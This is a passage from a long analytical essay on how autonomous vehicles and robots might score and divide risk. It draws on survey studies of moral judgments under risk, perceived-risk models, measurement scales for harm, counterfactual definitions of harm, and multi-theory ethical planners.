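Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, had already tested the trade-off with explicit probabilities. Krügel (2024), in a doctoral thesis also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes the three studies, which had 1,011 participants in the United States. In the third study, an empty self-driving car approaches a narrow stretch of road and has to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker's accident risk is always 1%, while the group's is 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. Each participant saw only one of these four versions.

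When the risks were equal, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker. This share fell gradually as the group's risk fell. Krügel reports nearly identical answers in the second study, where a trolley would either certainly kill one person or have some chance of killing five. When that chance was 20%, 49% of participants still chose to sacrifice the one person.

At that point, expected deaths are the same for both options. The share fell gradually to an even split, which means that some people switched before the tie, accepting more expected deaths in return for a lower chance that anyone would die. If everyone had minimised expected deaths and chosen at random in a tie, the split would still have been even at that point, but the share would have stayed high until then and dropped suddenly.

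### Why the Moral Machine can't supply risk weights

The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, is far larger, with almost 40 million judgments from people in 233 countries and territories. Volunteers saw pictures of unavoidable crashes and chose which of two groups the car should spare. According to Krügel, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones.

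Every outcome in the experiment was certain. A person who spares five people rather than one shows that they consider five deaths worse than one, but not whether they consider a 1% chance of five deaths worse than a 4% chance of one. Someone who minimises expected deaths and someone who applies the leximin rule to people's risks would both spare the five, so even millions of these answers wouldn't help a designer choose between the two rules.

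Studies with uncertain harm can distinguish between such rules. In four experiments, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*) asked participants to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

### Fitting weights to choices

The road workers can show how a choice puts a bound on a weight. In the cost function of Geisslinger and colleagues, *w<sub>B</sub>* is the weight of average risk and *w<sub>E</sub>* the weight of equality. Assume that an accident kills everyone in its path. The worst harm is then the same for both options and drops out. If *p* is the group's risk, the remaining costs for the six workers are:

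$$J_{\text{group}}=\frac{5p}{6}\,w_B+\frac{p}{3}\,w_E,\qquad J_{\text{single}}=\frac{0.01}{6}\,w_B+\frac{0.01}{3}\,w_E$$

As long as *p* is below 1%, endangering the single worker has the lower cost if:

$$\frac{w_E}{w_B}<\frac{5p-0.01}{2\,(0.01-p)}$$

| Group's risk | Expected deaths if the car endangers the group | What endangering the single worker implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050 | No bound, since every positive *w<sub>B</sub>* gives this answer |
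| 0.8% | 0.040 | *w<sub>E</sub>* is less than 7.5 times *w<sub>B</sub>* |
| 0.5% | 0.025 | *w<sub>E</sub>* is less than 1.5 times *w<sub>B</sub>* |
| 0.33% (not in the study) | 0.017 | *w<sub>E</sub>* is less than half of *w<sub>B</sub>* |
| 0.2% | 0.010 | *w<sub>E</sub>* is negative |

The opposite choice bounds the ratio of the two weights from the other side. Someone who endangers the single worker at 0.8% but the group at 0.5% has an equality weight between 1.5 and 7.5 times the average-risk weight. A question at 0.33% would be useful because it would test whether the equality weight is more than half the average-risk weight, the level above which a planner can start levelling down.

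The last row is a problem for the cost function. If the answers in the road version matched those in the trolley version, about half of the participants endangered the single worker at 0.2%. No positive equality weight reproduces that choice, and a weight of zero makes the two options tie. These participants may think that five deaths in one accident are more than five times as bad as one death. Krügel notes that many people would give major disasters this kind of extra weight, which expected utility doesn't allow. A designer who wanted to follow these judgments would have to add a term to the cost function, since adjusting the existing weights wouldn't help.

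The 10% who endangered the group when the risks were equal don't fit the cost function either. To allow for such answers, a designer can assume that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the lower cost:

$$P(\text{endanger the single worker})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(J_{\text{group}}-J_{\text{single}})}}$$

A computer then searches for the weights and the value of *β* that make the recorded answers most probable. A high *β* means people's answers follow the costs closely. Doubling both weights and halving *β* gives the same predictions, so the answers determine only the ratio of the weights. If each person answers only one question, the designer can't tell whether the participants firmly disagree with each other or are all unsure. Asking each person several questions would distinguish these two cases.

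Geisslinger and colleagues say that most road users prefer to minimise overall risk. The road-worker answers are consistent with this when the risks are equal, but the gradual fall shows that some people no longer follow this preference as the group's risk drops.

### How much danger people feel

A survey of felt risk instead tests whether the score rises when people feel more threatened. In the largest study described here, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 2,164 people watched short clips of 105 motorway events, such as a car merging and braking hard in front of an automated vehicle. They rated the most dangerous moment in each clip, which produced 141,628 ratings.

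The researchers used these ratings to infer how felt risk changed from moment to moment. They assumed that each scripted event, such as the start of braking, adds a response that rises quickly and fades slowly, and they searched for the combination of responses that best matched the clip ratings. They checked the method against recordings of 25 people who had rated their risk continuously in a driving simulator. Over nine events, the inferred curves differed from the recorded ones by 0.29 points on average (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 10, with a mean rank correlation of 0.72. This was a fairly easy test, because they gave the method the highest recorded rating in each six-second segment and included only one of the four types of motorway event.

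Clips with the same peak risk could differ in how long the felt risk lasted. This difference matters when combining risks over time, because Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest value, while Tolksdorf and colleagues add the values up. The clip ratings can't show which rule is closer to people's experience, because raters were asked about the most dangerous moment, which favours the highest value.

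The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the inferred curves from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on conflict-related cues while felt risk was rising and more on stability-related cues while it was falling. A score that gives each cue a fixed weight would miss this change, though the network provides only indirect evidence of what people pay attention to.

Some computed measures track felt risk better than others. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) presents PCAD, a model of the risk felt by drivers supervising a partly automated car. PCAD combines the severity of a possible collision with how hard it would be to avoid, which it measures using the gap between the car's velocity and a safe one. On two data sets, one for merging and one for avoiding obstacles, PCAD generally predicted felt risk better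 than three other models but took longer to compute.

No single score can match everyone's sense of risk. *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) reports that gender, age and driving experience significantly influence how much risk people feel. The person's position also matters. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that risk measures correlate with perceived risk, but point out that people may feel in danger when a vehicle cuts in from their blind spot, even if the manoeuvre is safe. Both studies by He and co-workers took the viewpoint of someone using the automated vehicle, so their results may not hold for the people around it.

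People can also feel safe when they are in danger. In the delivery example, the pedestrian looking at a phone feels no risk until the robot bumps into her, so a score fitted to her feelings would count the near pass as harmless. Felt risk is more useful as a separate outcome. A team designing a robot arm could have people stand beside it and rate how risky its motions feel, using only motions within the contact-force limits. If some of those motions frightened people, the team could add fright to the planner's list of outcomes, as suggested for the delivery robot, and leave the estimate of injury unchanged.

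### From what people accept to what is right

Krügel and Uhl argue that public judgments should influence how automated vehicles divide risk. Under contract theories of ethics, one person may impose a risk on another only if the people affected have agreed that it is acceptable. Training a planner on the judgments of a representative sample could approximate such an agreement. People also give these judgments in advance, without knowing which road user they will be, whereas a driver in traffic tends to favour their own interests. Krügel adds, following Hansson, that being able to calculate a risk doesn't qualify engineers to decide whether it is acceptable.

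That last point is a good reason not to leave the decision to engineers, but a majority's approval isn't the consent of the people it outvotes. With a split like the 49% above, that would be about half of the respondents. The German sample was representative of people aged 18 to 69, so it left out children and older people, who also cross roads. In the sample, 93% had a driving licence and 78% drove at least twice a week. A rule that moves risk from drivers to pedestrians could therefore win majority approval in a survey like this even if most pedestrians rejected it. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe automated vehicle must limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable populations as well as achieve a positive risk balance. A designer could require the fitted weights to meet such a limit.

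Designers already reject some popular preferences. The Moral Machine's participants strongly preferred to spare the young, but Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores age. The same kind of survey supports the public's preferences about age and about the number of victims, so a designer who follows only the second must justify that choice with an argument about age and numbers. Some philosophers similarly object that surveys collect preferences without testing the arguments for them. Krügel also reports worries that preferences may be racist and may change once people have experience with automated vehicles.

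How a question is set up may also affect the answers. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* covers a study that found a preference for default actions in moral judgments under risk. If people favour whatever the car would do by default, a researcher could influence the result by choosing the default. The answers about the road workers are somewhat reassuring, since they hardly differed from the trolley answers despite the new setting and much lower probabilities. But both versions forced participants to pick a victim. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) examined attitudes towards letting the system choose at random, which could appeal to someone who thinks the single worker deserves a chance too.

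Disagreement between cultures may be a smaller obstacle than the Moral Machine suggested. Its countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. In Krügel and Uhl's eight-country survey of everyday risks, by contrast, the vast majority of people in every country weighed severity as well as probability, and the countries hardly differed in how they did so on average.

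People within each country can disagree even when the countries' averages are similar, and agreement wouldn't make a preference right. Geisslinger and colleagues allow the weights to vary by culture or even by individual, but don't settle how much variation is permissible. Individual settings would be hard to defend on the contract view, because a cyclist beside the car would bear a risk that the passenger chose.

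## Do the numbers carry ethical meaning?

Even if everyone agreed on how a planner should divide risk, its totals could be meaningless, because multiplying a severity by a probability makes sense only on certain kinds of scale. A meaningful total might still leave out something that makes an action wrong, such as a lack of consent.

### Which severities a planner can multiply

Suppose one action has a 50% chance of causing a grade 2 injury, and another has a 20% chance of causing a grade 4 injury. If the AIS grades serve as severities, the first action is worse, by 1.0 to 0.8. But the grades only put injuries in order, and other numbers would keep the same order:

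| Severity scale | 50% chance of grade 2 | 20% chance of grade 4 | Worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 to 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | First |
| Squares of the grades | 2.0 | 3.2 | Second |
| Grades renumbered 0 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Second |

Squaring is plausible, since the Injury Severity Score squares the same grades. Renumbering keeps the gaps between grades equal but gives the mildest injury the same value as no injury.

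The two actions are equally bad if a grade 4 injury is 2.5 times as bad as a grade 2 injury. A designer therefore has to know how the step from no injury to grade 4 compares with the step from no injury to grade 2. This requires a scale where ratios of differences are meaningful and zero means no harm. The unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every severity by ten leaves the totals in the same order.

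A probability of serious injury passes this test. A harm of 0.4 means twice as many serious injuries per hundred collisions as a harm of 0.2, and zero means none. The expected deaths on a drone's ground-risk map also pass. However, a count of serious injuries measures how badly people fare only if all serious injuries are equally bad. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) sets aside the difference between lifelong disability and death because a car can't predict which one a collision will cause. But a car can account for the difference without predicting individual outcomes. If death makes up a larger share of serious injuries at higher speeds, a planner that ignores the difference underestimates the harm of fast collisions.

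Geisslinger and colleagues also suggest kinetic energy as a measure of harm. Energy has a true zero and meaningful ratios, but doubling the energy does not necessarily double the harm. With the invented injury curve for cyclists from earlier, raising delta-v from 5 to 10 m/s quadruples the energy and makes a serious injury 5.7 times as likely. Raising it again to 20 m/s also quadruples the energy, but makes a serious injury only 3.5 times as likely.

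The 1-to-5 ratings in *GuardianBench*, the heights in a tuned risk field and the fuzzy levels for autonomy all need further assumptions before their ratios mean anything. A designer could get those ratios by asking people the kind of question suggested earlier for overruled patients. If people would accept up to a 25% chance of a grade 4 injury to avoid a certain grade 2 injury, then grade 4 is four times as bad as grade 2, and the second action in the table is worse.

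Some people would refuse to set an exchange rate between injuries and deaths, because they think none exists. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries equal one death, which few people believe. In earlier work, Kolker and colleagues avoid such exchange rates by sorting utilities into classes, so that any difference in a higher class outranks every difference in a lower one. They acknowledge that this gives absurd results when the chance of the more important outcome is tiny. A car whose planner put death in a higher class than delay would never drive, since every trip carries some chance of killing someone. Anyone who lets the car drive therefore accepts some exchange rate between delay and small risks of death, even if they can't say what it is.

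### The case for scoring risk

Geisslinger and colleagues defend risk scores by comparing them with three other approaches. Fixed rules are easy to program, but designers would need a rule for every unusual situation, and the rules can conflict. A utilitarian cost function works in any situation but may lead the vehicle to sacrifice one person for several others. A system that learns virtues from examples can't explain its decisions, and if it learns from human drivers, it picks up common behavior, which may not be ethical.

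Like Goodall, Geisslinger and colleagues value a risk score because it covers ordinary driving as well as dilemmas and leaves a calculation that investigators can inspect. It also shows trade-offs, such as whether a car between a cyclist and a truck puts more risk on the cyclist or on its own passengers. Regulators have dealt with risk shifted onto other road users before, as when the European Union banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, because they endanger pedestrians and cyclists.

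These are good reasons to calculate risk, but they don't favour one way of combining risks over another. The average-risk term in Geisslinger and colleagues' cost function is utilitarian, so any ethical advantage over utilitarianism has to come from the other terms. Rules can also allow for uncertainty, for example by barring any manoeuvre with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury.

### Consent, benefit and who imposes the risk

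The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected harm doesn't account for whether people consented to a risk, who benefits from it and who imposes it. Suppose the delivery robot exposes two people to the same risk of 0.001. One is the customer, who ordered a parcel and knows the robot is coming, and the other is a passing cyclist. The expected harm is the same for both, but the risk to the cyclist seems to need more justification.

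A designer could respond by giving the cyclist's risk twice the weight of the customer's, much as Geisslinger's responsibility term gives some people's risk less weight. The total would then no longer be a predicted number of injuries. Weights also represent consent poorly, because a customer who accepts a risk of one in a million hasn't partly accepted a risk of one in a thousand. A limit on each person's risk works better, set lower for people who haven't agreed to any.

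Another reply is that nobody could drive if every cyclist had to consent first. People in traffic impose risks on each other and all benefit from travelling, which reasonably justifies the ordinary risks of driving. This justification is less convincing for a delivery robot, because the cyclist may never order anything from the company. Hansson's objection therefore counts against relying on expected harm alone, though a designer who accepts it still needs to know how large the risk is.

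### Judging people's prospects or their outcomes

*Contractualists*, who defend the contract theories mentioned earlier, ask whether anyone affected could reasonably object. They disagree about how to apply this test to risk. On the *ex ante* view, people may object only to their prospects before anyone knows what will happen. On the *ex post* view, the objections that count are those of whoever ends up hurt.

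Suppose a fleet of delivery robots passes a million different cyclists, with a one in a million chance of killing each one. On the ex ante view, each cyclist can object only to a tiny risk, which faster deliveries might outweigh. On the ex post view, there is a 63% chance that someone will die so that other people get their parcels sooner, and that person's objection outweighs any number of faster deliveries.

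Both views have awkward consequences. The ex post view seems to forbid most road traffic, since somebody will eventually die for other people's convenience. The ex ante view permits a company to cause deaths it can predict almost with certainty, provided it spreads the risk across enough people. Expected harm is the same whether one person faces certain death or a million people each face a one in a million chance of it, so it supports neither view.

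Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a way to treat concentrated and spread risks differently. The designer applies a weighting function *w* to each person's probability of harm before adding up:

$$w(p_1)+w(p_2)+\dots+w(p_n)$$

The result depends entirely on the function, as these illustrative choices show:

| Weighting | One person certain to be harmed | 100 people with a 1% chance each |
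|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 1 |
| *p*² | 1 | 0.01 |
| √*p* | 1 | 10 |

Squaring the probabilities matches the common feeling that it is worse to single out one victim. Taking the square root has the opposite effect. Beckers and colleagues explain that people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them, so psychology doesn't settle the choice. Squaring would also suit a careless company, because the million passes would have a total score of one in a million even though the company should expect one death.

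A company could avoid the weighting function by reporting two numbers, the highest risk to any one person and the expected number of injuries across the fleet. It would also have to break the second number down by group. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would object much more strongly if all the victims came from one poor minority than if they were selected at random. A planner that scores one manoeuvre at a time can't detect such a pattern.

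### Rights that are not for trading

Some critics hold that there are things nobody may do to a person, however much others gain. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this to Kant, for whom people are ends in themselves and nobody may use them solely as means. They report that the German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But the commission allowed software to minimise the number of victims if it works from forecast probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

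This exception clearly covers an engineer who writes the software years before a crash. It is harder to apply at run time, when the car's cameras have already detected the cyclist but nobody knows whether she will be hurt.

Following Hansson, Kolker and colleagues say that a right not to be injured would be too restrictive if it forbade a robot from taking any risk of injuring someone. They describe the usual alternative, which forbids an action only if the probability of violating the right exceeds a threshold. This threshold is hard to set. Letting it rise with the action's benefits makes the right part of an elaborate utilitarian calculation, which defenders of the right wanted to avoid. But a fixed threshold ignores those benefits, so an ambulance would have to stop for the same risk as a pizza delivery.

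Some rights are easier to program because they concern how a plan works. A planner could respect Kirchmair and Paulo's ban on using people as barriers by discarding every plan that succeeds only if it hits someone. It could then compare the risks of the remaining plans. The objection from rights is therefore a reason to rule out some actions before scoring.

### Harm as being made worse off

On the most widely held philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. If the agent took action *a* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is:

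$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}$$

Here *ā* is a default action, such as giving no treatment, *y\** is an outcome that might have followed it, and *U* is the person's utility. I have simplified the original formula slightly by leaving out the circumstances of the decision.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

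| What happens to patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | 60% | 80% |
| Survive without a cure | 20% | 0% |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20% | 10% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so their expected harm is the same. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the counterfactual harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. An agent can include this preference by maximising *U* − *λh*, where *U* is utility, *h* is counterfactual harm, and *λ* sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. With any positive *λ*, the agent prefers Treatment 1.

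Giving deaths after Treatment 2 a higher severity can't achieve the same result in general. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an agent with any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will sometimes choose a needlessly harmful action after the environment changes, even if it is retrained. Using their own method on a model of the drug aripiprazole, they found doses that cut harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit.

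No trial could confirm the 10% in the bottom row. The figure depends on the assumption that Treatment 2 is as likely to kill a patient who would have survived untreated as one who would have died. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, the harm would be zero, and if it killed only those who would have survived, the harm would be 20%. The trial would record the same number of deaths in all three cases. Richens and colleagues recognise that the calculation requires a causal model as well as data. Injury records can show that an expected harm is wrong, but they can show that a counterfactual harm is wrong only if everyone accepts the causal model behind it.

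The robot's choice also depends on the default action. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot apply the formula to each person separately, and the default is the near pass. Nearly all the expected harm of the wide pass then counts as caused by it, because the cyclist would have been safe if the robot had stayed on the pavement. With *λ* above about 0.1, the robot takes the near pass, which is consistent with the complaint that the cyclist had no part in the encounter. If the default is instead to wait until the pavement is clear, all the expected harm of either pass counts as caused by that pass, and the robot takes the wide pass for any value of *λ*.

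### The driver and the safety fence

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that comparing an action with a default action can miss obvious harms. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine to which the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, then by this comparison the doctor caused no harm. A simple comparison also fails when another danger would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants were about to die in a rebel attack. The bombing harmed them, even though they would have been no better off without it.

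Their own definition uses a default *utility*, the level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below this level and the person would have preferred the alternative outcome used for comparison. The default can depend on custom. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but perhaps not in a country where waiters don't expect them.

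Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to an automated car that finds a stationary car in its lane. The automated car would hit the other car in 8 seconds, but the system gives its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5 for hitting the fence, 0 for hitting the stationary car, and 1 for being unhurt.

Compared only with doing nothing, the car helped Bob. Beckers and colleagues conclude that it harmed him, because their test for causes can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Bob's car never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt if it hadn't hit the fence. They add a category of *strict harm*, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and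 that he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, the car had a third option that would have left him unhurt, and he suffered strict harm too.

*Quantifying Harm* turns the definition into a number. If *d* is the default utility, *u*(*o*) the actual utility and *u*(*o′*) the utility of the contrasting outcome, the harm is:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr)$$

If several contrasts are possible, the largest value counts. The following table applies the formulas to both of the manufacturer's options, with a default utility of 1:

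| Car's action | Bob's utility | Richens and colleagues, default "do nothing" | *Quantifying Harm* | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Minimising either of the first two harm scores would not lead a car to steer away from the worse crash. Doing nothing scores only 0.5 in the fourth column because the best the car could have done was leave Bob at 0.5. The strict version ranks the actions correctly, but *Quantifying Harm* sets it aside on the grounds that it rarely makes a difference. The other measures can still help if the planner uses them alongside utility, as Richens and colleagues do by maximising *U* − *λh*.

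The two teams also disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% apparently consists of the patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have been cured by Treatment 2, since 80% of 20% is 16%. Failing to give a better treatment therefore counts as a harm. Richens and colleagues respond that their rivals' definition blames harmless actions and is too hard to compute in all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues expect the models to stay small, which may be realistic for a court deciding Bob's case but is less so for a planner that compares thousands of trajectories through continuous space.

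### Choosing the action that is easiest to defend

Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure that doesn't require a single score. A person imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible, given what they knew at the time. For example, someone who turns down an apple for a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii can defend the choice even if they lose, while someone who takes the apple will regret missing a good chance of the holiday.

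Kolker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. For every possible outcome, the program creates an argument that it was acceptable to take the action that led there. It then compares each pair of outcomes from different actions. An objection succeeds if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome didn't?
- Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action?

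For a utilitarian principle, the program instead checks whether the other outcome had a higher utility and whether the other action had at least as high an expected utility. An action's *acceptability* is the total probability of its outcomes that face no successful objection. The program chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

They tested it on an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the library could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed. This would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would misuse the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. These are the results for different values, with the expected utilities calculated from the published probabilities:

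| Value of passing | Value of others finding out | Expected utility if it recommends | Expected utility if it doesn't | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

With a single utilitarian principle and one class of utilities, no objection can succeed against the action with the highest expected utility, so the program always chooses that action here. The procedure adds something to expected utility maximization only when there are several principles or classes.

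In the last test, Kolker and colleagues added a rule against misusing data to the utilitarian principle from the first row. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. Not recommending it has an acceptability of 0.3, because the student fails in 70% of cases and those cases are open to a utilitarian objection. The library therefore doesn't recommend the book. It would do the same if the student's life depended on the book, because an objection counts in full whatever the stakes. The designers could prevent this by ranking the principles, but they would then have to decide which principle matters more.

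### Planning with several moral theories

Kolker and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to sequences of actions. Their planner first discards every policy that is worse than another by some standard and better by none. It then compares the remaining policies by their *non-acceptability*:

$$N(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\,k(h)$$

Here *h* is a possible history under policy *π*, *P*(*h*) is its probability, and *k*(*h*) is the number of successful objections to it. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total. Designers can also rank the theories. Objections from lower-ranked theories then don't count against a policy that is better under a higher-ranked one.

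The test case is a dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. The next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying, while Carla would have a 10% chance without hers.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
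| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

The results follow the designers' priorities closely, which makes the planner's decisions easy to explain. If Carla's welfare comes first, even a small risk to her outweighs Hal's almost certain death. Ranked goals caused the same problem for vehicles.

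The planner still relies partly on a single number, because it chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. With one theory, the number has a fairly clear meaning, which is the probability of ending up with a decision that the theory condemns. With several theories of equal rank, it depends on how many the designers list. If they entered Carla's welfare twice under different names, objections on her behalf would count double. Read literally, the formula also counts each objecting history separately, so describing one outcome as two would change the total. The accompanying explanation, however, suggests one objection per theory.

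The calculations took between 52 and 77 milliseconds for a problem with only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A care robot could perhaps use it to decide whether to respect a patient's refusal of medicine, but it would be too slow for a car that has to compare thousands of trajectories several times a second.

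### Measuring wrongness or recording a judgment

On a strong reading, an ethical risk score measures how wrong an action is, much as a thermometer measures temperature. This would require calibrated probabilities, a suitable severity scale and a moral theory on which wrongness depends only on what the score includes. Engineers can make progress on the first two, but the moral theory is much harder to defend because some actions with equal scores don't seem equally wrong. For example, the two treatments have the same expected harm, as do swerving into a bystander and using someone as a barrier.

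Whenever designers add a term so that the score gives the right answer in a difficult case, they have already decided what the right answer is. A defender of the strong reading could reply that these cases only call for a better formula, since early thermometers were also crude and people first judged them by their own sense of hot and cold. But different kinds of thermometer came to give matching readings, and physicists explained what they were measuring. Ethical scores differ on which action is worse, and there is no independent way to find out which score is right.

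On a modest reading, the score records value judgments made by the designers, or by whoever instructed them, and other people can dispute those judgments. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, gives some support to this view. It distinguishes moral questions, in which a person asks how to treat other people's interests, from political ones, in which a community asks what to do about its shared ends. A driver who puts speed before safety faces a moral question, while a legislature deciding how software should balance the two faces a political one. A community could then set the score's weights as it sets speed limits, without first agreeing on a moral theory.

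Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge political decisions by how well they promote the ends the community has chosen. This makes it hard to criticise a community that chooses to move risk from drivers to cyclists. A cyclist who calls the decision unjust, and not merely ineffective, is appealing to a standard the community didn't set. On the modest reading, people can still object to a score on moral grounds, but they have to argue for their objections because the score doesn't provide the answer.

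The modest reading fits the evidence better, but it doesn't make the whole score a matter of opinion. A planner's estimate that a manoeuvre has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury is a factual claim that may be false. Some weights also don't record a judgment. The exponent *γ* was tuned only to balance the cost terms, but it determined whether the delivery robot endangered the cyclist or the pedestrian, even though nobody had judged that one of them mattered more.

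Designers can make a weight easier to dispute by translating it into consequences. In the earlier example of delay against injury, a weight of 100 means accepting one expected serious injury for every 100 seconds saved, and a weight of a million means accepting one for every eleven and a half days saved. Almost anyone can say whether saving 100 seconds is worth a serious injury, even though few people have an opinion about whether the weight should be 100 or a million.
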